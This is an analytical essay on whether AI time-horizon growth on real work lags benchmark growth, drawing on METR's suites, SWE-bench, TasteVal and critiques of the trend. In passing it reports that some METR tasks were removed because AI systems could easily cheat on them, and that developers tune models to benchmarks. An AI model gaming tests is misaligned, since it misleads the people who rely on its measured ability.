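The most common argument for a widening gap starts with reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that the model must be able to start again, make many attempts efficiently and get a reward for success. Wei concludes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it.

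Benchmarks with automatic scoring meet the same conditions. METR points out that anything a program can grade can become a training task, so a benchmark that didn't overstate real-world performance at all would have to be more realistic than the AI companies' own training tasks. In 2025 Thomas Kwa of METR guessed that horizons would double every three to four months on well-defined tasks, but only every seven months on more realistic ones. That would make γ, the growth rate of real-work horizons divided by that of benchmark horizons, about 0.5.

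Easy checking also helps after training. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an agent can write its own tests and keep improving its program until it passes them, so it can usually recover from a bad decision. The article estimates that the 50% horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas is about 20 times the horizon on METR's suite, whereas its author had expected a factor of 4. Judgement seems to be improving much more slowly, possibly because it comes mostly from pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, where progress may be two to three times slower than in AI overall. If so, and if real work depended on judgement alone, γ would be between a third and a half.

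Yet the same article estimates that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are only two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, and that this gap is not growing rapidly. It suggests this is because performance drops most between tasks that agents can check for themselves and tasks that only their trainers can easily check, and drops much less from there to tasks that are hard for anyone to check. If most of METR's tasks are in the middle group, they already share the main disadvantage of real work, which is that agents can't easily check their own results.

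Progress on hard-to-check work may also be less visible. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested whether 12 models released over three years could reproduce an AI safety experiment, and scored their code against 14 requirements. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed as a whole, so pass-or-fail scoring would have shown a sudden breakthrough, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. The early attempts were so poor that an automatic check would have found almost nothing to reward, which suggests that some tasks become checkable as models improve. However, this is only one task, and models eventually solved it. It shows that progress can be hidden, but not that it's as fast as on benchmarks.

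If reinforcement learning drives the gap, AI should have improved more slowly on work without automatic checks than on work with them as companies expanded this kind of training. If AI has improved equally fast on both kinds of work since then, that would be strong evidence against the argument. The effect could also be temporary, because companies can't keep raising the share of computing power they use for reinforcement learning.

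Developers may also tune their models to the benchmarks. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, collected 28 examples of AI systems that did well in tests but disappointed in use. One, a widely used program for predicting sepsis in hospital patients, missed 67% of cases despite strong results in internal validation. Mondal and Bhardwaj partly blame Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people make it their target. But these examples only show that a gap exists. Tuning would widen the gap only if it intensified, and scores on public benchmarks should then rise faster than scores on similar tests that developers have never seen.

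### The slowest part of the job

Newman compares AI progress to Wright's law, the observed pattern in manufacturing that a product's cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The percentage differs between products. Wind turbines, for example, have become cheaper more slowly than solar panels or transistors. AI could likewise improve at different rates on different kinds of work as developers put more effort into it. If real-work and benchmark horizons each grow as a power of that effort, then real-work horizons are a power law of benchmark horizons, and γ is the ratio of the two exponents.

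The analogy makes unequal growth plausible but doesn't explain why progress would be slower on real work. It's also imperfect because solar panels and wind turbines come from separate factories, whereas one AI model does many kinds of work. If horizons in very different fields all doubled at the same rate, the analogy would be much weaker.

Unequal growth has a larger effect when a job needs several skills at once. Suppose half of an agent's failures initially come from checkable steps and half from judgement. Failure rates halve every 3.6 months on checkable steps, as they do on benchmarks, and every 7.2 months on judgement. The benchmark horizon then grows tenfold a year, while the horizon for the whole job grows 4.8-fold in the first year, 3.8-fold in the second and 3.4-fold in the third, eventually settling at about 3.2-fold a year, the rate for judgement alone. A study of only the first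 year would underestimate the eventual slowdown.

A similar bottleneck limits how much labour AI saves. METR notes that doubling the time horizon does not double automation, because even if an agent needs help half as often, its remaining failures are likely to be more complicated and take people longer to fix. This argument would fail if the time people spent on each fix did not increase as horizons grew.

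The usual reply is that companies can reorganise the work. If a manager makes the judgement calls and gives the agent only the checkable parts, the length of the parts the agent can complete can grow at the benchmark rate. This works only where the judgement calls can be separated from the checkable parts, and someone still has to make those calls.

### Adaptation after release

A model's benchmark score is usually fixed soon after its release, but its usefulness can keep growing. Users learn what to give it, companies connect it to their files and calendars, and programmers improve its scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work. Redwood Research expects large gains from fairly simple improvements to scaffolding. Greg Burnham, Epoch AI's head of benchmarking, argued on an Epoch podcast that even if progress had stopped at the level of GPT-4, businesses would have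 needed a while to find all its uses.

Adaptation closes the gap only if it carries over from one model to the next. If users start again with every model and need a year each time, real work stays a year behind benchmarks. But connected calendars, written records of meetings and automatic tests remain in place when a company changes models, so later models can start with a smaller gap. Ho's emails show that this will be uneven, because access to a calendar is easy to arrange but recording everyday conversations raises problems of privacy and security. Companies could measure the effect by testing each new model on their own work in its first week. If the first-week gap did not shrink over successive models, adaptation would not be carrying over.

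The reliability handicap could shrink too, if employers compared AI with people instead of with a fixed standard. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* estimates that the horizon doubled every 1.9 months when measured against human performance, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. But Ho notes that some of the professionals used for comparison failed because they were bored or because the pay scheme rewarded giving up early. If better-motivated people rarely failed on long tasks, most of this faster growth would disappear.

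### Training on realistic work

AI companies are also trying to close the gap by buying or building training tasks that imitate the work of particular industries. Burnham suspects that they now train on many more kinds of task than outsiders see, which could explain why coding agents are useful for work that doesn't resemble any public benchmark. Newman has asked how far developers can get by "putting an insane number of things in distribution", that is, by adding ever more of the world's tasks to the training data.

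Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, expects this to be slow. One supplier says an engineer spends about a week building a training task to fix a single observed failure. For most jobs, the data needed to build such tasks is also missing. Programmers have left a huge public record of their actual work, but for work such as negotiating deals or running companies, the internet mostly has descriptions of how people do it. Reed argues that AI companies can get the missing data only by deploying their models in the economy and persuading customers to share the results. If Reed is right, the gap could widen while companies concentrate on coding and AI research, and narrow later as their models spread to other jobs.

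How quickly the gap narrows depends on how well the training generalises. Researchers could test this with two sets of tasks from the same occupation, one similar to the training tasks and one that developers have never seen. If scores rise only on the first set, companies will have to build and pay for each improvement separately, and the gap will close only where they choose to do so.

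## How well the benchmark growth rate itself is known

These arguments all compare how fast real-work and benchmark horizons grow, so an error in the benchmark rate matters as much as an error in the real-work rate. In 2026, METR and several outside analysts re-examined the time-horizon data. Their results agree fairly well on growth since 2019 but less well on growth in the last two or three years, the period that most studies of real work cover.

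In a January 2026 note for METR on the limitations of time horizons, Thomas Kwa, a main author on the original paper, explained which of its results he still stood by. He wrote that the most important numbers were the slope of the long-run trend and the date when a straight extrapolation reaches a horizon of one working month, which was 2030. He thought the horizon of any particular model mattered much less. He had no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and he thought it made little difference to the slope whether GPT-2's was half a second or three seconds. About 13 doublings separate GPT-2 from Opus 4.5, so a factor-of-two error in one model's horizon is small compared with the whole trend.

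### A larger set of tasks

The same month, METR repeated the measurement on a different set of tasks for *Time Horizon 1.1*. It added 73 tasks, and it removed 15 and revised 53 others, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or AI systems could easily cheat. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then estimated new horizons for 14 models.

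| Models released | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two trends in the first row agree partly because they share data. METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and used their old horizons in both trends. Those models are the only early points, and points far from the middle of a fitted line influence its slope most.

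Measured growth since 2023 was faster because the new tasks lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of recent ones. The horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and that of the November 2023 version fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and Opus 4.5's rose from 289 to 320. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

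The new figure of 131 days is barely within the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. That interval describes how far the estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks, but about two-thirds of the new suite's tasks came from the old one. The recent growth rate therefore seems quite sensitive to the choice of tasks.

The difference is large enough to change the conclusion about real work. If real-work horizons had doubled every 165 days since 2023, the deployment discount would be constant when measured against the old suite but would double about every 21 months when measured against the new one. The AI systems and the work would be the same in both cases.

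The choice of starting year affects the estimated doubling time even more than the choice of suite does. On the new suite, the doubling time for models since 2024 is less than half that for models since 2019. The latest figure from Kinniment and colleagues, 3.6 months, is between the new suite's estimates for the periods since 2023 and since 2024.

METR measured how long humans took on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. On the old suite, it measured 6 of 14 long tasks. The newest models' horizons depend heavily on these long tasks, so errors in the estimates would mostly affect the recent end of the trend.

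### Errors in the human times

METR's calculation treats every task length as exactly known, even when the length comes from a single successful attempt or a researcher's estimate. When ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the task lengths in November 2026, the confidence intervals on the horizons widened by only 14%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10%, or at most about 11 days for a doubling time of 3.6 months.

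Kwa had given a reason to expect this. The longest tasks in METR's suite are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, a range of about 13 doublings. If the error in the human times grew steadily with task length and reached a factor of two for the longest tasks, it would change the growth rate over the full range by about 8%. If the whole error fell within the 6.5 doublings between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, it would change the growth rate for that period by about 15%. Kwa also passed on a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that if METR systematically overestimates or underestimates the length of long tasks, it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

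ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger professionals did the harder tasks. If they did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, recent models' horizons would be underestimated, and true growth would be faster than METR's figure.

Other errors probably work in the opposite direction. In a March 2026 analysis for METR, Alexander Barry estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of 4. With this much noise, METR will tend to have overestimated the length of the tasks with the longest recorded times, which inflates the horizons of the best models.

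Barry estimated the size of the effect by adding noise to the task lengths, measuring how the horizons changed and extrapolating back to zero noise. With this correction, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 36%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 38 minutes, while those of models before Opus 4.5 hardly changed. The method is very uncertain, and Barry could not rule out either no reduction or a 60% reduction.

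The horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 was also unusually sensitive to the choice of tasks. When Barry left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, it fell by 40%, while the estimates for most models moved 5% to 10% in either direction. Almost all of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and Barry suspected that the drop reflected how much a few tasks can affect estimates at the top of the range.

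A 36% reduction is 0.64 of a doubling, or only about 8% of the growth between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.6. But Cotra notes that Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had a horizon of about 12 hours, compared with 5 for the older model. If the correction applied only to the newer model, it would remove half of that apparent jump. Growth rates measured over a few months are therefore almost useless, even on METR's own tasks.

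### When minutes do not measure difficulty

Even perfectly measured human times could give a misleading growth rate if they are a poor guide to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian investigated this in October 2026 using the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each candidate together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. METR's formula assumes a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time, but Nguyen and Fithian fitted a spline, a flexible curve that lets the relationship bend.

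To check whether the extra flexibility improved predictions, they repeatedly fitted the model to four-fifths of the task families and predicted results on the rest. Their models beat the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. The curve was close to straight except for the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

The flat stretch can distort a growth rate considerably. Suppose ability rises at a steady pace that doubles the horizon every six months on the steep parts of the curve, and that a doubling on the flat part needs a third as much improvement, so it takes two months. A horizon that rises from 4 minutes to 4 hours then goes through 2.9 quick doublings and 3 slow ones in about 24 months, an average of four months per doubling. A forecaster who extended that average would expect eight-fold growth in the next year, but the true figure would be four-fold.

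This problem mostly doesn't affect METR's published growth rate, because each model's horizon depends on its results across the whole suite. That is probably why Nguyen and Fithian's direct estimates of ability match METR's horizons so closely after rescaling. METR's trend can be read as steady growth in ability, converted into hours at an average rate. The problem would affect a study of real work more if most of its tasks took between 2 and 30 minutes.

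The flat stretch may also help explain why METR's new tasks moved GPT-4's horizon so much. If a model succeeds about as often on 20-minute tasks as on 3-minute ones, small changes in its results can greatly change the task length at which its success rate crosses 50%. Nguyen and Fithian's models gave substantially different horizons for six AI systems that METR had placed between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new horizons fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest systems, all the curves nearly coincided. A trend that starts with GPT-4 in 2023 therefore begins in the range where horizons are hardest to estimate.

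### Whether growth is exponential at all

A doubling time describes the whole trend only if growth is exponential. METR's logistic formula converts a model's results into a horizon, but it contains no release dates, so nothing in it makes horizons rise at a steady rate over time. *How to game the METR plot* nevertheless argued that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from the formula, since a new model needs to solve only one more task to stay on the line. Nguyen and Fithian call the exponential growth entirely empirical and do not dispute it.

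Ge, Bastani and Bastani made the most direct challenge in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026). They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, the latest being GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. This type of curve looks exponential at first, rises fastest at its inflection point and then levels off. They put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, already past when the paper was published. Their curve missed the measured horizons by about 5 minutes on average (root-mean-square error), compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential.

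This comparison favours the S-curve, as Ge and colleagues partly acknowledge. They chose their curve to minimise errors in minutes, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. In minutes, missing GPT-5's horizon by 10% is a larger error than overestimating GPT-2's a hundredfold. The S-curve therefore mostly describes the last few models. METR objects to such fits because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

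An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. The best models of mid-2025 had horizons of somewhat under two hours, so the curve implies a ceiling of roughly three to four hours. METR had already measured Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, at nearly five hours. In early March 2026, after correcting its calculations, METR put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval whose lower end, 5.3 hours, is also above the implied ceiling.

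Ge and colleagues also proposed a more complex model, in which a system's horizon is the product of its basic ability and a boost from reasoning, the step-by-step thinking that AI companies began to train into models in 2024. Each part follows its own S-curve. Basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was projected to pass its own in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's original exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

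Later results contradict this forecast too. Extending the old 196-day trend from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a horizon of about six and a half hours in July 2026, but Opus 4.6 had passed that by February. By the autumn, the best models could reportedly finish tasks that take a person about a week. Ge and colleagues could reply that their curve assumes no new breakthroughs, and that one must have occurred. But unless they say in advance what would count as a breakthrough, no result could refute their model.

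They said they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and that point has held up better than their curves. Jonas Moss reached a similar conclusion the same month in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. The four growth curves he tried fitted METR's data equally well. Under exponential growth, the doubling time was 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1, almost exactly METR's figure for growth since 2023. The exponential curve reached a one-month horizon in September 2028 on average, a curve with accelerating growth reached it ten months earlier, and a curve that levels off almost never reached it.

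One of Moss's four shapes allowed growth to be faster or slower than exponential, and its fit to the data was faster than exponential. The main doubt about the recent benchmark trend is therefore how much it has sped up, and there is little sign that it has slowed.

### Which errors cancel in a comparison

Errors that multiply every horizon by the same factor do not affect the growth of the gap. For example, Kwa notes that METR could have averaged human times with the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean. That would have made task lengths about 25% longer, but if the increase was similar for short and long tasks, the slope would have stayed the same.

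If researchers test the same models with the same software on both benchmarks and real work, a poor setup is likely to lower a model's results on both, so much of the error specific to that model cancels in the ratio. When METR switched to different testing software for its new suite, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly lower on the same tasks. If METR had used the new software for the benchmark and the old software for real work, that drop would have looked like a change in the gap.

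If researchers grade the same attempts at the same tasks in two ways, errors in the human times largely cancel as well, because both horizons use the same task lengths. The cancellation is incomplete when the stricter standard gives much shorter horizons. The benchmark horizon may then depend on day-long tasks with estimated times, and the real-work horizon on one-hour tasks that people have completed. The noise Barry describes would inflate only the benchmark horizons of the newest models, making the gap seem to widen. If stronger professionals did the hardest tasks, the bias would go the other way.

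Differences in the period do not cancel at all. Horizons on METR's new suite have doubled every 131 days since 2023, so if real-work horizons had doubled at the same rate, the gap would have stayed constant. But comparing that real-work rate with the 196-day benchmark trend since 2019 would suggest that real work was catching up, and comparing it with the 89-day trend since 2024 would suggest that it was falling behind.

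## Growth rates on tidy tasks, messy tasks and other kinds of work

Comparing groups of tasks within a single test keeps the period the same. Researchers can sort the tasks by how closely they resemble real work and check whether the same models improved more slowly on the realistic ones. METR tried this in 2025 and added more open-ended tasks in 2026. Other groups have since built tests of particular kinds of judgement.

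### Messier and tidier halves of one suite

For the original time-horizon paper, Kwa and colleagues scored just over 100 tasks, all those lasting a minute or more, against a list of 16 messiness factors. These included whether the task was novel, whether it limited some resource and whether the environment changed while the AI was working. For tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But on tasks shorter than an hour, they made the same 40-point gain on the messier half as on the less messy half, and progress on the messier half showed no sign of a plateau.

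With so few tasks, this result is imprecise. If each half had 30 tasks shorter than an hour, and 40% of them went from failure to success, each rise would have a standard error of about 9 points. The difference between the two rises would have a standard error of nearly 13 points, so the true difference could be as large as 25 points in either direction. Equal rises therefore make it unlikely that AI had stopped improving on messy tasks, but it could still have been improving on them at half the rate it was on tidy ones.

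Even the messier half of the tasks was tidy compared with most jobs. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that none of the tasks involved other autonomous agents. Few tasks penalized a single mistake, and the environment typically changed only when the AI acted on it.

They also read transcripts of 31 failed attempts by GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's o1. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its failures, while o1 did so in only 2. But o1 gave up too early in 16, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The comparison is not quite fair to o1, whose failures came from harder tasks. These counts don't show whether missing information causes a growing share of failures, because the categories describe what the agent did wrong and not what it lacked. Kwa and colleagues did notice that agents still struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to search for relevant information.

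### Tasks from real software projects

Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real issues in large open-source projects such as Django. The horizon on this test doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on METR's suite. If both figures were right, AI would have been improving about twice as fast on issues from real projects as on METR's tasks.

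METR suspected that the human times had distorted the faster trend on SWE-bench Verified. Those times were estimates for an engineer who already knew the code, whereas METR's own times came from people who were new to each task. Newcomers may lose proportionally more time on easy issues, because they have to get to know the code even for a small fix.

Suppose a newcomer takes ten times as long as an insider on a five-minute issue, but only twice as long on a four-hour one. Progress from five minutes to four hours on the insiders' scale is 5.6 doublings. On the newcomers' scale, the same progress is from 50 minutes to eight hours, or 3.3 doublings. The doubling time would then be 120 days instead of 70, which is much closer to METR's own figure.

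SWE-bench Verified would be weak evidence about messy work even with perfectly accurate figures for how long its tasks take humans. Its tasks come from real projects, but its makers kept only those that were well specified and that a program could check.

In a third experiment, Kwa and colleagues gave AI agents a small set of issues from METR's own code, which the models had not seen in training. The agents did worse than expected from the staff's completion times, but about as well as expected from the contractors' times. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as staff, so an agent with a ten-hour horizon based on contractors' times would have a horizon of half an hour to two hours based on staff times. This is a large difference in level, but the set was too small to show whether the difference was changing.

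### Should the messier half be the headline?

Witkin, the best-known critic of these results, argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR should have led with the messier half of its tasks because they are more like real software work. No model had succeeded on more than 30% of them. That figure presumably covers long tasks as well as short ones, since a 40-point rise on the short ones would have taken the best models above 30%.

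This is a reasonable point about the level of AI capability. If a model succeeds on half of the tasks of a given length but only 30% of the messy ones, its horizon on messy tasks is about 2.7 times shorter, assuming a β of 0.6. That is a delay of ten months if horizons double every seven months, and five months at the current pace. But a lower success rate at one date doesn't show whether growth is slower. The evidence on growth from the same tasks is imprecise, but it favours a constant gap.

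Witkin also thinks the errors in METR's task times probably differ between tasks, which could change the doubling time, whereas an error of the same proportion in every task would not. Many of the people METR timed were working outside their speciality, and specialists might save a much larger share of the time on long tasks than on short ones. The long tasks would then be shorter, and AI progress slower, than METR estimates.

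Suppose specialists could do an eight-hour task in a fifth of the time but were no faster on a one-minute task. The two tasks would then be 6.6 doublings apart instead of 8.9, and a doubling time of 3.6 months would rise substantially, to 4.9 months.

Witkin also argues that the human times are too long, but correcting them would make AI progress look faster. Witkin cites METR's review of recordings of 50 human attempts, which found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Removing this overhead would shorten short tasks by the largest proportion, which would put more doublings between short and long tasks. If a ten-minute task really takes five minutes and an eight-hour task still takes eight hours, there are 6.6 doublings between them instead of 5.6.

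ErnestScribbler's re-analysis could not test Witkin's point about specialists. If the point is right, the measured benchmark growth rate is too high, but that doesn't imply that real work is falling further behind. Correcting the error would bring the benchmark trend closer to parallel with any slower trend that researchers had measured independently on real work.

Witkin's concern about training data is more relevant to the gap. HCAST, which supplied 97 of METR's 170 original tasks, groups its tasks into families. Of the 35 families that Witkin could identify in METR's suite, 11 had public solutions and another 10 consisted of public tasks. If newer models had memorised more of these solutions than older models had, benchmark scores would have risen faster than real ability. However, when METR left out its public tasks in 2026, most models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%.

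One reader replied that critics should predict specifically where the trend will fail to generalise. Some critics had predicted that it would not hold outside software engineering, and METR had already tested this.

### Nine benchmarks in different fields

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated horizons from published scores on nine existing benchmarks. For each, METR needed an estimate of how long the tasks take people. It could fit both the horizon and β when it had results for individual tasks or groups of tasks. When it had only an overall score, it assumed a β of 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce that score. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut usually gave horizons within 25% of those from the full method.

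| Kind of task | Horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, contest mathematics, science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or a browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving system | Measured differently | About 20 months |

Computer use is the clearest example of a large gap in level without an obvious gap in growth. METR put it about two years behind the leading fields. A fiftyfold gap in level is 5.6 doublings, so a two-year delay implies a doubling time of a little over four months, similar to that for software. One possible cause of the low level is inaccurate mouse clicks, which accounted for 75% of the failures examined in the paper on OSWorld, the main test of computer use.

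But METR had only an overall score for OSWorld, so it had to assume β. If the true β were 1.2, twice the assumed value, the real growth rate would be about half the estimate. Also, a horizon 50 times shorter than 100 minutes is two minutes, and Fithian found that doublings on METR's software tasks become unusually easy at that length. If the same is true of computer use, its horizon could grow as fast as the software horizon for a while even if the underlying ability were growing more slowly.

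Doubling times that range from two to six months also produce large differences between fields. If one field doubles every four months and another every six, the first grows 64-fold in two years and the second 16-fold, so the ratio between them quadruples. METR warns that the result for any single benchmark is noisy, so some of this spread is probably error. The comparison is therefore better evidence that many fields are growing exponentially than that they are growing at the same rate.

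Progress was by far the slowest in self-driving, the only field for which METR used performance outside a benchmark. METR had no self-driving benchmark to compare it with, so we can't tell from this result how much of the slowness came from real-world conditions and how much from the field itself. Tesla's system is also a different kind of AI from the language models in most of the other tests.

METR found two cases where a seemingly natural measure of difficulty did not work. Models answered questions about longer videos almost as well as questions about shorter ones, and o1's success on SWE-Lancer, a test made from freelance programming jobs, had no significant relationship to the price of the job. A trend in the length of the videos that AI can handle, or in the price of the jobs it can do, would therefore be a poor measure of growth in its ability.

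The choice of fields to benchmark may matter more than any of these measurements. Researchers are likely to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon, which favours fast-growing fields. METR noted that the benchmarks left out most of the key skills in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. It concluded that it did not know how large the gap between benchmarks and real tasks was, or whether the gap was "a constant-factor or rate difference".

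### Longer tasks and judgement in METR's 2026 update

By 2026, METR's suite was running out of difficult tasks. To measure a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released in June, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities.

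Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about how to measure success and which information to prioritise. METR judged that the model was probably on trend overall, but unlikely to be able to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

In November, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks to the suite that they estimated would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks that depend on judgement. Progress remained exponential on tasks with checkable results, with the horizon doubling every 3.6 months. Models were still weaker at tasks that needed judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America.

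In one of the judgement tasks, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers then scored. The task is close to a real job because useful evaluations would be valuable to METR itself. The researchers did not consider any of the models' evaluations useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Of these two tasks, only evaluation design has a reported comparison over time. METR described the best performance of a year earlier as "clearly below the bar" and that of newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar". The second description is hard to reconcile with the statement that none of the evaluations was useful, unless work can pass the bar and still not be worth using.

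If the comparison over time is right, judgement on this task improved as benchmark horizons grew about tenfold. But two verbal grades can't be turned into a growth rate, because "clearly below" might have meant close to the required standard or very far from it, and the standard might have changed. Researchers could measure progress better by also having staff with different amounts of experience design evaluations, and grading all the designs blind. They could then say, for example, that models had advanced from the level of a new intern to that of a second-year employee, and compare that with progress on coding tasks.

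Matt Putz, one of the report's authors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives an idea of why. It tested whether AI models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, discussed disagreements and revised their scores, and the test kept only judgements they were strongly confident in. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing.

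The test has only 92 pairs, so the model's score has a standard error of about 5 points. That is small enough to show that the model was worse than people. But a later model would have to score about 74%, which is almost the human level, for its improvement to pass the usual significance test. The required score would be somewhat lower if researchers compared the two models pair by pair. Baig and colleagues needed long discussions among experts to get these 92 pairs, so a much larger test would be expensive.

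### A growth rate for research taste

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured a growth rate for one kind of judgement, the ability to design experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. Their test has eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model being tested decides which experiments to run, and a separate coding agent runs them and reports the results. The coding agent is the same for every model, so differences in coding ability shouldn't affect the comparison much. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100 chip or 120 hours of real time, whichever comes first.

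Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best expert attempt on each as the standard. They measured taste as efficiency, so a model that reaches the expert's score with half as much compute has a multiplier of 2. Of 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An Opus 5.5 run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

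The research-taste multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025 (interval 1.7 to 5.0 months), about as fast as METR's time horizon. Before then it had doubled only every 14 months, while horizons on METR's suite had doubled about every 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023. A forecaster using only the earlier data could have concluded that research taste was growing at a third of the benchmark rate, while one using only data since December 2025 would have found no lag.

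The acceleration disappears when Jaffe and Sherburn use the final score instead of the multiplier. On that scale, the best models have doubled their performance every 14.6 months throughout. Both results can be correct if experts make quick progress at first and then slow down, as in this hypothetical example:

| Computing used by the expert | Expert's score | Multiplier of a model that ends with this score after 40 hours |
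|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 40 | 1/8 |
| 10 hours | 60 | 1/4 |
| 20 hours | 70 | 1/2 |
| 40 hours | 75 | 1 |

Suppose models gain 5 points every three months. The multiplier doubles as they go from 40 to 60, which takes a year, and also doubles as they go from 70 to 75, which takes three months. Its doubling time falls from 12 months to 3, even though the score rises at a constant rate.

The acceleration in the multiplier could still matter to an AI company with limited computing power, which benefits directly if its models need fewer experiments to reach a given result. The final score is more relevant to someone who wants to know how good the result will be. The multiplier measures computing saved and the time horizon measures hours of human work, so similar doubling times don't prove that the gap between judgement and coding is constant.

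The result counts against the view that judgement improves slowly whatever developers do. But TasteVal tests judgement where feedback is fairly quick, since the model can run an experiment, see the result and try again. It also gives each model a fixed problem, so it doesn't test whether the model can find a problem worth solving.

Choosing research questions may be harder for AI than carrying out the research. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) uses *SnyderBench*, a political science test, to compare AI research ideas with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. In January 2026, Hall had run a more limited trial in which AI did the data collection, analysis and writing for a paper. It seemed impressive at the time, but by November he considered it almost trivial.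 AI had improved at carrying out research fast enough for people to notice without a formal measure, but Hall and Myers don't yet have a trend for how well it chooses questions.

### From test tasks to work outside tests

If AI performance had clearly improved more slowly on the messier test tasks than on the tidy ones, that would be strong evidence that performance on real work will fall further behind benchmarks, because most real work is messier still. Equal growth on both is weaker evidence for a constant gap, because the slowdown could begin at a degree of messiness that the test doesn't reach.

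Suppose no model can solve tasks that lack essential information, and such tasks make up 0% of the tidy test tasks, 5% of the messy ones and 40% of real work. On all other tasks, better models raise the success rate from 10% to 50%. Overall success then rises by 40 points on the tidy tasks and 38 on the messy ones, a difference far too small for METR's experiment to detect. On real work it rises by only 24 points, from 6% to 30%, and it can never exceed 60%.

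Testing messier tasks would help, but a program can't score most of them. People have to grade them, which is slow and expensive, so the most realistic tests tend to have the fewest tasks and the least precise estimates of growth. Differences between the groups of tasks can also be mistaken for a change in the gap. This problem largely disappears when software maintainers judge the same code that automatic tests have already scored.

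## The same code judged by tests and by maintainers

In March, METR (2026) made the most direct comparison so far by asking software maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review code that automated tests had already graded.

### The design

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 real issues from twelve open-source projects. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of those projects (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest), which supplied 95 of the issues. METR used solutions that five AI models, dating from June 2024 to September 2025, had already written for Epoch AI's benchmark runs.

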